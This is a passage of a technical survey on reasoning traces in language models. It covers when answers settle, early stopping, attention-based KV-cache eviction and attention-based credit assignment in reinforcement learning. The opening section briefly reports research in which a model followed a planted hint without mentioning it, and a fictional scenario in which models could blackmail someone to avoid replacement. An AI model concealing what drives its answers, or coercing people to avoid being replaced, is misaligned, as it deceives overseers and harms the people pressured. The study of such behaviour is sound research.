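Attention weights are most informative about direct reading and can miss influence that reaches the answer through later tokens. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show this in *Thought Branches*. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, one trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the opening part of the trace and had the model continue 100 times.

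The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The hint was no longer there, so no token in the new continuations could attend to it, but it had already influenced the wording of the reasoning. When later tokens carry an earlier token's influence in this way, evicting the earlier token is safer, but attention becomes a misleading measure of its contribution, because the answer may not attend to the original token at all.

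Repeated steps cause a different error. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) notes that when a trace repeats a step, attention tends to concentrate on the later copy, so the earlier one gets a low score. Deleting the earlier copy is then usually harmless. But the later copy's high score doesn't show that the model needs it, since the model might be able to use the earlier one instead. If the system evicts the earlier copy, the later one becomes irreplaceable, but its attention score may hardly change.

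Tests that delete one step at a time err in the other direction, by underestimating a step's importance. If a trace states an essential fact twice, deleting either copy alone may change nothing, so both can look unnecessary. A model can also write the deleted content again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until a sentence's content stayed out of the rest of the trace, using a fictional scenario in which models could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When the content stayed out, planning sentences stood out as important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. A model may restore evicted content in the same way, which would help explain the longer outputs under R-KV.

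## How early the answer is settled

No system can measure answer attention before the answer exists, but a model's answer may be fixed long before the reasoning trace ends. In that case, a system could prompt the model for its answer early and measure which reasoning tokens that answer attends to.

### Forced answers and probes

The usual test cuts a finished trace at some point, closes the reasoning block, adds a phrase such as "The final answer is", and compares the model's forced answer with its final one. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, do this after every sentence. If $A_i$ is the answer after sentence $i$ and $A_0$ is the answer with no reasoning, the last switch comes after sentence

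$$t^* = \max\{\, i : A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\}$$

Locating $t^*$ takes the whole trace, because a model that has given the same answer 50 times in a row may still change it.

Another test predicts the final answer from the model's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained attention probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. An attention probe learns how to weight the activations of all the tokens so far. Probes that used only a single token's activations performed near chance. For comparison, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge from the text alone whether the model had reached an answer.

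A forced answer may not show what a model has settled on. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, interrupted Llama-3.1-8B and told it to answer in two or three words. With 99% of the text written, the forced answer matched the final one on 88 of 100 school exercises but only 57 of 100 olympiad problems. Mismatches so close to the end probably come from the interruption. A forced answer can also make a model seem settled before it is. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model given a completed chain of reasoning tends to read off the stated answer instead of retracing the steps, so a forced answer may just copy a candidate from the text.

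Afzal and colleagues found that a probe could predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answer would be correct. The probe's accuracy was 60% to 76.4%, compared with 53.5% to 69.1% for a text classifier that saw only the question and 50% for guessing. This does not show that the answer was already settled, because the probe may be detecting how hard the question is for the model. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes predicting success from finding a settled answer, and points out that a model can also commit to a wrong answer.

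### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues' results differed sharply between two multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout the trace in 215 of 522 cases. On GPQA Diamond, the accuracy of the probe, the forced answers and the text monitor started near chance and improved together.

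The difference was measured as the gap between the probe's rate of improvement and the monitor's. For DeepSeek-R1, this gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227. A benchmark's difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

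The table shows Datta and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B on four kinds of task, followed by their results on three harder benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many fields.

| Task | Answer never changed (%) | Switches per trace | Tokens after last switch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7 | 0.2 | 41.3 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6 | 3.6 | 35.7 |
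| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 0.9 | 64.7 |
| Mathematics, numeric answers | 19.4 | 7.2 | 42.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39.2 | 10.8 | 49.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.5 | 10.9 | 45.7 |
| AIME 2026 | 27.2 | 14.3 | 16.4 |

The last column must leave out traces with no switch, or the figure for choosing a tool would be close to 100%. Many switches were brief flips, and smoothing these out reduced the average number of switches on AIME from 14.3 to 2.1. Even so, the last switch that remained after smoothing came about two thirds of the way through the AIME traces, and the last switch of any kind came 84% of the way through. The AIME percentages suggest a sample of only 11 or 22 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 5.2% of the answers were correct, so an answer that settled early was usually wrong.

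The decision to call a tool seems to be the clearest case of early commitment. *Therefore I am. I Think* reports that a linear probe could sometimes decode this decision before the model generated its first reasoning token. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, so the early signal affects what the model does.

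How early the answer is settled depends on the model as well as the difficulty of the question. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) excluded traces where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, then looked for the sentence that most increased its confidence in a forced answer. On mathematics, logic and science questions, this sentence came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Google's gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B. The model family affected the sentence's position more than the benchmark did.

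To check that the later text mattered less, they changed 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME traces by up to 5. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed only numbers after the key sentence, and in 61% when they changed numbers up to that sentence and removed the text after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the first version left a derivation intact.

Other studies of mathematical reasoning also find that models reach their answer well before the end. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, found that models typically converged on their final answer after 60% of the steps. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that, across eight models, the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but improved accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. The first candidate appeared earlier on easier problems.

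These averages can be misleading for memory management because long traces are the ones that fill the cache. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) forced an answer every 512 tokens on the harder problems of MATH-500 and compared each trace only with itself. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the accuracy of forced answers in traces that were still running rose by 8.5 percentage points for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and by 20.0 for the 7B version. Many long traces were evidently still unsettled when a system with a small cache would already have evicted much of their text.

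### Stopping when the answer repeats

While a model is still reasoning, we can't know whether its current answer will last, so we have to judge from the trace so far. Mao, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Early Stopping Chain-of-thoughts in Large Language Models*, prompt the model for an answer after each line of reasoning and count how many times in a row it gives the same one. If these runs last 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 9 lines, the last run is 6 lines longer than the one before. Their method, ES-CoT, stops the reasoning when this increase reaches a set minimum, normally 10, and a t-test finds it significantly larger than earlier increases.

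ES-CoT cut tokens by about 41% on average. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, its early answer matched the full trace's answer on 87% to 97% of problems, depending on the benchmark. But on AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 73% to 50%. The early and full-trace answers differed on 22% of those problems, so nearly every difference must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The proof for the method assumes that the chance of giving the final answer rises steadily along the trace, which is apparently false for hard problems.

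Zhou and colleagues replayed several stopping rules on finished traces and found the same trade-off. A rule based on repeated answers cut the 1.5B model's token use by 42% but lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%. Using the correct answer to choose the best stopping point cut token use by 39% and raised accuracy to 79.1%. Early answers are often good enough, but it is hard to tell when they are.

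Probes may give a better signal. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once a probe's confidence reached 95%, which saved 68% of the model's tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of its accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect when GPT-OSS-20B had reached its final answer. The probe fired too early in 6% of MATH-500 traces and in 3% to 20% of traces on other benchmarks.

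### Think Clearly

A provisional answer can also guide eviction while the model continues to reason. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think Clearly*, interrupt the model at fixed intervals with a short prompt. It states that time is up and that the model should stop thinking and write a one-sentence summary, and it ends with the marker that closes the reasoning block. The model processes this prompt but never writes the summary. The system needs only the attention that the closing marker $e$ pays to each reasoning token $t$, in every layer $\ell$ and head $h$:

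$$s_t^{(\ell,h)} = \alpha^{(\ell,h)}(e, t)$$

In finished traces, this marker tended to attend to passages that started the reasoning or stated key conclusions. The researchers also noticed that redundant tokens often came in contiguous stretches. They therefore divide the trace into passages at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "So", and score each passage $r$ by its average over all $H$ heads:

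$$c_r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H\,|r|}\sum_{h}\sum_{t \in r} s_t^{(\ell,h)}$$

Here $|r|$ is the number of tokens in the passage. In each layer, the system sorts the passages from lowest to highest score. If it has to evict $k$ tokens, it takes as many as it can from the lowest-scoring passage, then moves to the next:

$$n_i = \min\Big(|r_i|,\; k - \sum_{j<i} n_j\Big)$$

Each head deletes its lowest-scoring tokens if it needs only part of a passage. The system then removes the prompt, and the model resumes its reasoning.

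Suppose $k$ is 50 and the two lowest-scoring passages have 40 and 60 tokens. The system deletes all of the 40-token passage and the 10 lowest-scoring tokens of the other. A useful number in a rambling passage can be deleted this way, even if its own score is higher than that of most tokens the system keeps.

Choi and colleagues used this mainly to improve accuracy. On six mathematics benchmarks, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 57.9% with the full cache and 63.4% with Think Clearly, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 52.6% to 55.9%. They attribute the gains to removing distracting text. The table shows the Qwen-based model's percentage accuracy on AIME with other ways of choosing which tokens to evict.

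| Tokens evicted | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 23.3 |
| Random | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Lowest accumulated attention (H2O) | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Think Clearly | 46.7 | 36.7 |

Think Clearly beat random eviction by only three problems on one set and one problem on the other, and the paper reports a single fixed seed. The cap of 8,192 tokens may also have lowered the full cache's score. *LazyEviction* reports 46.7% for the same model with a full cache on AIME problems, the same as Think Clearly's best score here. Eviction may have helped partly by getting the model to finish within the cap.

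The summary prompt contributed less than the grouping into passages. The closing marker alone gave 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 70.0% on AMC 2023. Adding the prompt changed these to 36.7% and 77.5%, and then adding the grouping raised them to 46.7% and 82.5%.

These runs saved hardly any memory, since the average cache shrank by only 3% for the Qwen-based model and 1% for the Llama-based one. A separate test on MATH-500 limited the 1.5B model's cache much more tightly. The model scored 42.6% with the full cache. With half the cache, it scored 40.2% using Think Clearly and 39.2% to 40.0% using the three other methods. With a quarter, it scored 36.0% using Think Clearly and 35.4% using StreamingLLM, the best of the other methods. Every method kept the question, which may explain the narrow gaps between methods, as in the experiments on random eviction.

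The prompt adds roughly 30 tokens to process at each interruption, which occurs every 200 generated tokens for the Qwen-based models and every 100 for the Llama-based one. The model can process the prompt tokens in parallel, and Choi and colleagues call the slowdown marginal but give no timings. The method also works only with models that mark the end of their reasoning.

### When a provisional answer misleads

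Think Clearly starts evicting tokens long before most hard problems are settled. In a trace of 7,000 tokens, it would interrupt the model about 35 times. If the last switch came after 84% of the trace, as in the AIME 2026 results, about 29 of those interruptions would come before it.

A forced answer can also follow the latest sentence instead of the reasoning as a whole. At 90 points where R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a correct answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a remark that pointed to a supposed error and gave a wrong value. Answers forced right afterwards were correct in 32.2% of cases and repeated the wrong value in 64.4%. When the model continued reasoning, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the remark. A round of eviction just after the remark could have favoured tokens that supported the wrong value, even though the model usually went on to answer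 correctly. The experiment didn't measure attention, so it doesn't show how far the scores would have shifted.

Confidence is only a partial safeguard, because a model can revise a confident guess. Scalena and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B gave an average probability of 0.69 to the confident guesses it later revised. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the output of a print statement in Python 3. The probe's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 syntax rose to 90% as the model worked through the options, but at step 38 the model noticed the difference between the versions and changed its answer. A summary written before then would probably have drawn on the Python 2 analysis, and a system that evicted everything else could have lost text needed for the correction.

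If a model never abandons a wrong provisional answer, tokens chosen to support that answer also serve the final one, although evicting the rest could remove any remaining chance of a correction. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), the image-reading model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint of the trace in 33.8% of its errors.

The same tokens may not stay useful even if the answer doesn't change. A model may have the right candidate early but still need a list of conditions to check it against, and a one-sentence summary could leave that list unused. Choi and colleagues examined what the closing marker attends to at the real end of a trace, but not whether it attends to the same passages when they force the trace to end earlier.

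## Whether the decision can wait until the answer exists

A program that trains a model doesn't need provisional answers or forecasts, because it adjusts the model only after a checker has graded the finished output. It does have to assign each token a share of the credit or blame for that single grade.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several outputs for the same question, and the checker gives each a reward $r$, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO compares each reward with the others in the group. For a group of $G$ outputs, output $i$ has the advantage

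$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in the output gets this same advantage. Training then makes each token more probable in its context if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose the model writes four outputs and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantage is (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 for a correct output and −1 for a wrong one.

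| Output | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong start, then a sound method | 1 | +1 |
| 2. Sound method, slip in the last line | 0 | −1 |
| 3. Sound method throughout | 1 | +1 |
| 4. Wrong method throughout | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces the wrong start in output 1 as much as the method that replaced it, and discourages the sound method in output 2 as much as the slip that led to the wrong answer. Some of these errors cancel over many samples, since sound methods appear more often in correct outputs, and Zhang notes that the approximation works for shorter outputs. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that if all four outputs are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

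Credit in GRPO is slightly less uniform than the formula suggests. Suppose outputs 1, 2 and 3 open with the same few words. Training raises the probability of those words twice and lowers it once, which has the same effect as giving them an advantage of +1/3, based on their average reward of 2/3. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove this equivalence under mild assumptions and find that shared openings are common in practice. But once an output diverges from all the others, each of its remaining tokens gets the full +1 or −1.

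*OPPO* (2026) defines the ideal alternative. If $V_t$ is the expected reward given the text before token $t$, the token's credit is

$$A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$$

These credits add up to the final reward minus the expected reward at the start. In output 1, the chance of success might begin at 0.5, fall to 0.3 after the wrong start, rise to 0.9 with the sound method and reach 1 at the answer. The three stretches would then get credits of −0.2, +0.6 and +0.1.

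A finished trace records only what followed from the tokens the model chose, so it doesn't contain these values. Estimating $V_t$ requires many continuations from each point, which takes a lot of compute, as do the resampling tests of Bogdan and colleagues. Several groups have therefore looked in the attention weights for a substitute that takes less compute.

### Looking back and being looked back at

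In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) measure how far back each token attends and how much attention it receives from later tokens. They first sort the model's attention heads by the average distance over which they attend. They then average the attention weights of the 30% of heads with the shortest range, written here as $\bar\alpha_{\text{near}}$, and of the 30% with the longest, $\bar\alpha_{\text{far}}$.

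The Windowed Average Attention Distance (WAAD) of token $t$ uses the short-range heads:

$$\text{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \bar\alpha_{\text{near}}(t, s)\, \min(t - s,\, W)$$

$W$ is 10, so any distance beyond 10 tokens counts as 10. A token that gives 0.95 of its attention to its neighbour and 0.05 to a token 40 places back has a WAAD of 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45. If the split is 0.7 and 0.3, the WAAD is 3.7. Values stay low inside a stock phrase and rise sharply where a new phrase begins, because the model has to use text further back to predict what comes next.

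Future Attention Influence (FAI) uses the long-range heads and averages the attention that token $s$ receives from a set $T_s$ of later output tokens:

$$\text{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|T_s|} \sum_{t \in T_s} \bar\alpha_{\text{far}}(t, s)$$

During training, $T_s$ runs from 10 to 100 tokens after $s$. Tokens with a high FAI often hold definitions, intermediate results or decisions, though punctuation also scores high.

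Li and colleagues describe a pattern in which a token that attends to distant earlier text (a peak in WAAD) prepares a step, and an "anchor" token that later text keeps attending to (a peak in FAI) coincides with it or comes immediately after. On 70 school word problems, 52.5% of FAI peaks fell on or just after a WAAD peak, compared with 36.9% expected by chance. The pattern is a tendency, since nearly half of the anchors did not fit it.

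### Changing a single word

To test whether anchors shape the reasoning, Li and colleagues replaced one token with another to which the model had assigned a high probability, then let the model continue. They measured the overlap between the old and new continuations as the number of content words in both divided by the number in either. For this test, FAI covered attention up to the end of the output. The overlap averaged 0.534 after changes to high-FAI tokens and 0.631 after changes to low-FAI tokens, and was lower for high-FAI tokens in 87% of trials.

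One output began "To determine how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days". The word "much" had a high FAI. Changing it to "many" led the model to count packs of yogurt instead of working out a unit price. The answer was still correct, and the overlap was 0.383. Changing "much" to "long" led the model to calculate how many days $50 of yogurt would last, which was wrong. Changing the low-FAI word "over" to "in" left the rest of the output unchanged.

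In this example, part of the difference in overlap may come from how much each substitute changed the meaning, since "long" changes the question being asked, while "in" means much the same as "over". Overlap also measures changes in wording, which may not affect whether the answer is correct. The test measures the effect of writing a token, which is closer to credit than to future use, so it doesn't show how long the model needs to keep the token in its cache.

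### Three ways to share out credit

The training program multiplies the advantage of selected tokens by 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged. In the four-output example, selected tokens would get +1.5 in a correct output and −1.5 in a wrong one. Li and colleagues compare three ways of selecting them:

- Local-chunk credit selects the 40% of tokens where WAAD changes most from one token to the next, which are mainly the starts of phrases.
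- Global-anchor credit selects the 40% with the highest FAI.
- Coupled rhythm credit starts from the same anchors. If an anchor has a low WAAD and follows closely on a phrase start, the nearby text largely dictated it, so the rule passes part of its bonus back to the token that introduced it. With an even split, both tokens get a factor of 1.25.

Fast implementations of attention don't keep the attention weights, so the researchers run the question and the finished output through a separate copy of the model that saves these weights from five middle layers. The copy can process all the tokens in parallel, so the extra pass adds only 2.0% to 3.3% to the time of a training step.

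The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training. The task in Countdown is to make a target number from four given numbers, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles with many interlocking clues. The mathematics columns show the average over five benchmarks, with the model and the maximum output length in brackets. "High entropy" selects the tokens the model was most uncertain about.

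| Credit rule | Countdown | ZebraLogic | Mathematics (Qwen3-4B, 1,024) | Mathematics (Qwen3-8B, 1,024) | Mathematics (Qwen3-4B, 8,192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.6 | 83.9 | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 |
| Random | 55.0 | 89.3 | 37.1 | 39.6 | 44.7 |
| High entropy | 57.7 | 90.3 | 37.2 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Local-chunk | 59.9 | 91.4 | 38.6 | 41.3 | 47.2 |
| Global-anchor | 60.4 | 93.2 | 38.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 |
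| Coupled rhythm | 63.1 | 93.5 | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 |

Random selection accounts for more than half of the gain on ZebraLogic and about a quarter on Countdown, but almost none in mathematics. Reversing the ranking gives the best evidence that it matters. When the lowest-ranked 40% of tokens received the bonus under the coupled rule, Qwen3-8B's average fell to 32.5%, well below GRPO. Giving every token the factor of 1.5 produced 39.8%, so larger updates alone don't explain the improvement.

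The size of the gain is less certain. The coupled rule scored 43.2% when it selected 40% of the tokens, but only 40.2% to 40.7% when it selected 20%, 60% or 80%. This comparison used the same five benchmarks as the main result, so the chosen setting may look better than it would on new problems.

The choice of heads matters as much as the choice of tokens. When Li and colleagues averaged attention over all heads instead of the selected ones, the coupled rule's score on Qwen3-4B dropped from 39.2% to 36.5%, slightly below GRPO. Using all layers instead of the middle ones lowered the score to 35.1%. This fits Singh and Hakkani-Tür's finding that attention predicts importance well when a network's input identifies the heads the attention came from.

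High attention doesn't mean a step is right. In output 2, later tokens would probably attend to the sound method, and the bonus would then increase that method's penalty from −1 to −1.5. Even so, Qwen3-8B's average rose to 40.8% when the factor was applied only to negative advantages, and to 42.0% when it was applied only to positive ones. Li and colleagues say that their approach doesn't assess whether each step is correct and that they don't treat attention as a full causal account of the reasoning.

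### Whether the answer's attention adds anything

Although the answer is available when FAI scores the reasoning tokens, a horizon of 100 tokens means the scores hardly ever include the answer's attention. For example, a token written 500 tokens before the answer gets its score entirely from other reasoning tokens.

Extending the horizon didn't help. With global-anchor credit, Qwen3-4B averaged 38.2% with a horizon of 100 tokens, 37.5% with 200 and 37.4% when the horizon reached the end of the output. These differences are small, and a longer horizon also dilutes the answer's attention by averaging it with that of many more reasoning tokens. Starting the horizon too early did more harm. When FAI included the 10 tokens immediately after each token, accuracy fell to 34.8%, below GRPO's 37.1%.

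A later method from the same research group, FlowTracer, tests the value of the answer more directly. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* treats attention as a network of paths from the question to the answer. It first calculates how strongly each token $i$ connects to the answer through all later tokens $k$:

$$h(i) = \sum_{k > i} \alpha(k, i)\, h(k), \qquad h = 1 \text{ for answer tokens}$$

The method then sends one unit of flow from the question and divides it at each token in proportion to $\alpha(k,i)\,h(k)$. Suppose two later tokens each give token $i$ a weight of 0.4. One leads towards the answer and has $h = 0.5$, while the other belongs to an abandoned attempt and has $h = 0$. Then $h(i)$ is 0.2, and all of the flow through $i$ goes to the token that leads towards the answer. The 40% of tokens that carry the most flow get the factor of 1.5.

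The flow identifies tokens that the model uses. When the model regenerated its response to school word problems with attention to 20% of the tokens blocked, the answer changed in 45.9% of cases for high-flow tokens, 29.5% for random ones and 14.9% for low-flow ones. However, the flow was barely better than the coupled rule as a guide to credit. The averages were 43.4% with the flow and 43.2% with the coupled rule for Qwen3-8B in mathematics, and 63.2% and 63.1% on Countdown. With outputs of up to 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-4B gained 1.3 points over the coupled rule, so the link to the answer may matter more in longer traces.

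Most of FlowTracer's benefit comes from punctuation and other structural tokens. Qwen3-4B averaged 39.4% with the full method, 38.8% when only these tokens received the bonus, and 37.6% when only content words did. Rewarding a full stop or a line break changes how readily the model ends a step there, which may well improve its reasoning. These results are much weaker evidence that a memory system should keep the full stop, because eviction depends on the information stored at a token, not on whether writing that token was a good choice.

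### Heads that pick out the essential steps

ATTNPO does use the answer's attention, though its aim is to shorten traces. In Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, the score of a step is the answer attention per token, measured separately in each head. For a step $s$ and a final solution $F$, it is

$$S_s = \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{m \in F} \sum_{n \in s} \alpha(m, n)$$

To find out which heads to trust, the researchers took 300 questions that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered correctly at least seven times out of eight. They chose one correct trace for each question and had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label its steps as essential or redundant. They kept only the steps on which all three models agreed. They paired every essential step with every redundant one in the same trace and counted how often each head gave the essential step the higher score.

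The best head in the 1.5B model ranked 95% of the pairs correctly, and the best in the 7B version ranked 96%. Most heads did no better than chance. Nie and colleagues call the few good ones key-focus heads. They are mainly in the middle and later layers, and the ranking of heads changed little over 1,000 training steps. Combining several heads added little accuracy.

The 95% measures agreement with other models' reading of the text, on easy problems and unambiguous steps. The researchers avoided hard problems because exploration that looks redundant there may still contribute to the solution. In a causal check on AIME 2024, they deleted 30% of the steps from finished correct traces and asked the model for the final solution. Removing the highest-scoring steps reduced the model's success, but removing the lowest-scoring ones had little effect. As in the retention test of Guo, Chen and colleagues,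 the model only had to write up a solution it had already found.

The training reward is slightly lower for correct outputs that are longer than other correct outputs to the same question. A correct but long output can therefore have a negative advantage. ATTNPO adjusts the advantage step by step, using the average score from three key-focus heads:

| Correct output | Essential step | Redundant step |
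|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Full encouragement | Reduced encouragement |
| Negative advantage | No penalty | Full penalty |

The threshold between essential and redundant is roughly what a step would score if the final solution spread its attention evenly. For a solution of 200 tokens in an output of 2,000, that is 0.1. On a problem the model always solves, the method can then cut the reinforcement for a step that scores 0.04 to 40% of its original value. On harder problems, the threshold is lower, so the method treats fewer steps as redundant. It makes no adjustment to wrong outputs, because it is hard to tell which of their steps were essential.

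The results below average six mathematics benchmarks. Length-penalty training uses the same rewards without the attention scores.

| Training | 1.5B, correct (%) | 1.5B, tokens | 7B, correct (%) | 7B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 8,005 | 70.2 | 6,561 |
| Length penalty | 62.2 | 4,046 | 73.7 | 4,233 |
| ATTNPO | 61.8 | 3,114 | 73.1 | 2,922 |

All of the gain in accuracy came from the ordinary training. Using attention cut length by a further 23% and 31% but lowered accuracy by about half a point. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the smaller model lost more accuracy, scoring 36.4% with ATTNPO and 39.2% with the length penalty alone.

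The first part of the method, reducing the encouragement for redundant steps, shortened the 1.5B model's outputs to 3,167 tokens but lowered accuracy to 60.5%. The second part, sparing the essential steps from penalties, brought accuracy back to 61.8% at almost the same length. This suggests the scores identify steps worth protecting. A comparison with randomly chosen steps, like the one Li and colleagues ran, would strengthen the evidence.

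### Taking the signal back into generation

Choosing the wrong token does less harm in training than in eviction. If a credit rule selects the wrong token, that token gets 1.5 times its usual adjustment in the same direction, and each update averages the mistake over hundreds of outputs. But when an eviction rule wrongly evicts a token, the model loses it for the rest of the trace. A ranking only moderately better than chance can therefore improve training and still be too unreliable for managing memory.

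The rankings also don't measure whether a token still needs to be in the cache. An intermediate result can deserve credit and have a high FAI because the tokens just after it attend to it, even if the model no longer needs it after drawing its conclusion. ATTNPO's scores come closer to measuring future use, but they are computed from the final solution, so they miss steps that only later reasoning needed.

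Some of this information would still be available in time. In the form used for training, a token's FAI can be calculated 100 tokens after the model writes it. An eviction rule that always keeps the newest 175 tokens, as LazyEviction did in one test, could therefore use each token's FAI when deciding whether to evict it. The rule would need a fixed or running threshold, since it couldn't rank a token against text the model hasn't written yet. Li and colleagues didn't test FAI for eviction, and its success with a short horizon is little evidence of how well it would identify tokens that the model returns to thousands of tokens later.

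Key-focus heads might be more useful. DynTS trains its predictor on answer attention summed over every layer and head, and Think Clearly averages over all the heads in a layer. If only a few heads separate essential steps from redundant ones, both methods may be diluting their best signal. A predictor could instead learn the scores of three chosen heads from finished traces, without adding computation during generation. Think Clearly could use the same heads at each interruption. However, Nie and colleagues identified these heads while models wrote real solutions to easy problems, and the heads may behave differently when a system forces a summary halfway through a hard problem.

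## What no rule can do without seeing the future

Training can use the final answer to judge which tokens mattered, but eviction happens before that answer exists. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, caching, since the 1960s, and have proved how much worse a rule can do when it doesn't know which items a program will need next. In 2026, researchers also proved limits specific to attention.

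### Belady's rule

In ordinary caching, a program requests one item at a time from a cache with room for $k$ items. A request for an item in the cache is a hit. Any other request is a miss, and the system must fetch the item from slower storage and evict something to make room. If the system knows all the requests in advance, it can minimise misses by evicting the item whose next request is furthest away, a rule Belady published in 1966.

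Suppose the cache can hold two items and a program requests A, B and C over and over. The table compares Belady's rule with LRU, which evicts the least recently used item.

| Request | LRU | LRU cache afterwards | Belady | Belady cache afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | miss | A | miss | A |
| B | miss | A, B | miss | A, B |
| C | miss | B, C | miss | A, C |
| A | miss | C, A | hit | A, C |
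| B | miss | A, B | miss | B, C |
| C | miss | B, C | hit | B, C |

At the third request, LRU evicts A just before the program needs it again. Belady's rule evicts B, because A's next request comes sooner. If the pattern continues, LRU misses on every request and Belady's rule misses on every second one.

The competitive ratio of a rule is its number of misses divided by Belady's, on the worst possible sequence. *Learning-augmented online caching* (Skachkov, Ponomaryov and colleagues, 2024) reviews the known bounds. Without foresight, no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio better than the order of $k$, the number of items the cache holds, because an opponent can always request the item the rule has just evicted. A randomised rule can achieve a ratio of the order of $\log k$, because an opponent who can't see the random choices doesn't know which item is missing. For a cache of 4,096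 items, the natural logarithm of $k$ is about 8.3.

Predictions help if they are accurate. Let $\eta$ be the total error in the predicted times of next use, and OPT the number of misses under Belady's rule. Skachkov and colleagues prove that evicting the item with the furthest predicted use has a ratio of at most

$$\min\left\{1 + \frac{\eta}{\text{OPT}},\; 3 + \frac{3}{k}\cdot\frac{\eta}{\text{OPT}}\right\}$$

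With perfect predictions, the ratio is 1. Combining predictions with a randomised rule keeps the worst-case ratio on the order of $\log k$ even if the predictions are useless.

### Where attention differs from ordinary caching

A program either requests an item or doesn't, whereas an attention head gives some weight to every cached token. Counting misses would treat losing a token that would have received 0.1% of the attention the same as losing one that would have received 60%, though the first loss usually matters little and the second may ruin the result.

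A miss also has different consequences. In ordinary caching, the program recovers from a miss with one fetch and continues unaffected. A token evicted from the KV cache can't be fetched back, so a competitive ratio can't measure the damage.

Belady's rule also assumes a fixed sequence of requests, but eviction can change what a model writes next, as in the longer outputs that Zhu and colleagues found under R-KV. A count of misses would not include those extra tokens. For the same reasons, Dong and colleagues' Golden Eviction, which uses the future attention in a finished trace, lacks Belady's guarantee of optimality.

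### Following a chain of pointers

Xiao Wang (2026), in *How Much Cache Does Reasoning Need?*, studies pointer chasing, a task in which each step names the next item to look up. The input is a table of $n$ entries, each pointing to an entry in the same table, with no two pointing to the same one. The model starts at entry 1 and follows the pointers for a set number of steps. A chain of four links might be

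1 → 7, 7 → 3, 3 → 12, 12 → 5,

so the answer is 5. Until the model has read the first link, nothing distinguishes entry 7 from the rest of the table. If a random draw has kept half of a large table, each link survives with a probability of 0.5, and all four survive with a probability of about 0.5⁴, or 6%. If 3 → 12 is missing, the other three links are no use.

The theorem covers $T$ lookups in a row, each with a cache of $s$ entries. If the system chooses the caches without looking at the table, and the table is random, then

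$$P(\text{success}) \le \left(\frac{s}{n-T}\right)^T + \frac{2T^3}{n}$$

The proof counts the chains that fit in the caches. There are at most $s^T$ of them, and each chain without repeats has a probability of about $1/n^T$. The second term allows for chains that loop back on themselves. With 10,000 entries, a cache of 5,000 and four lookups, the chance of success is at most 7.5%.

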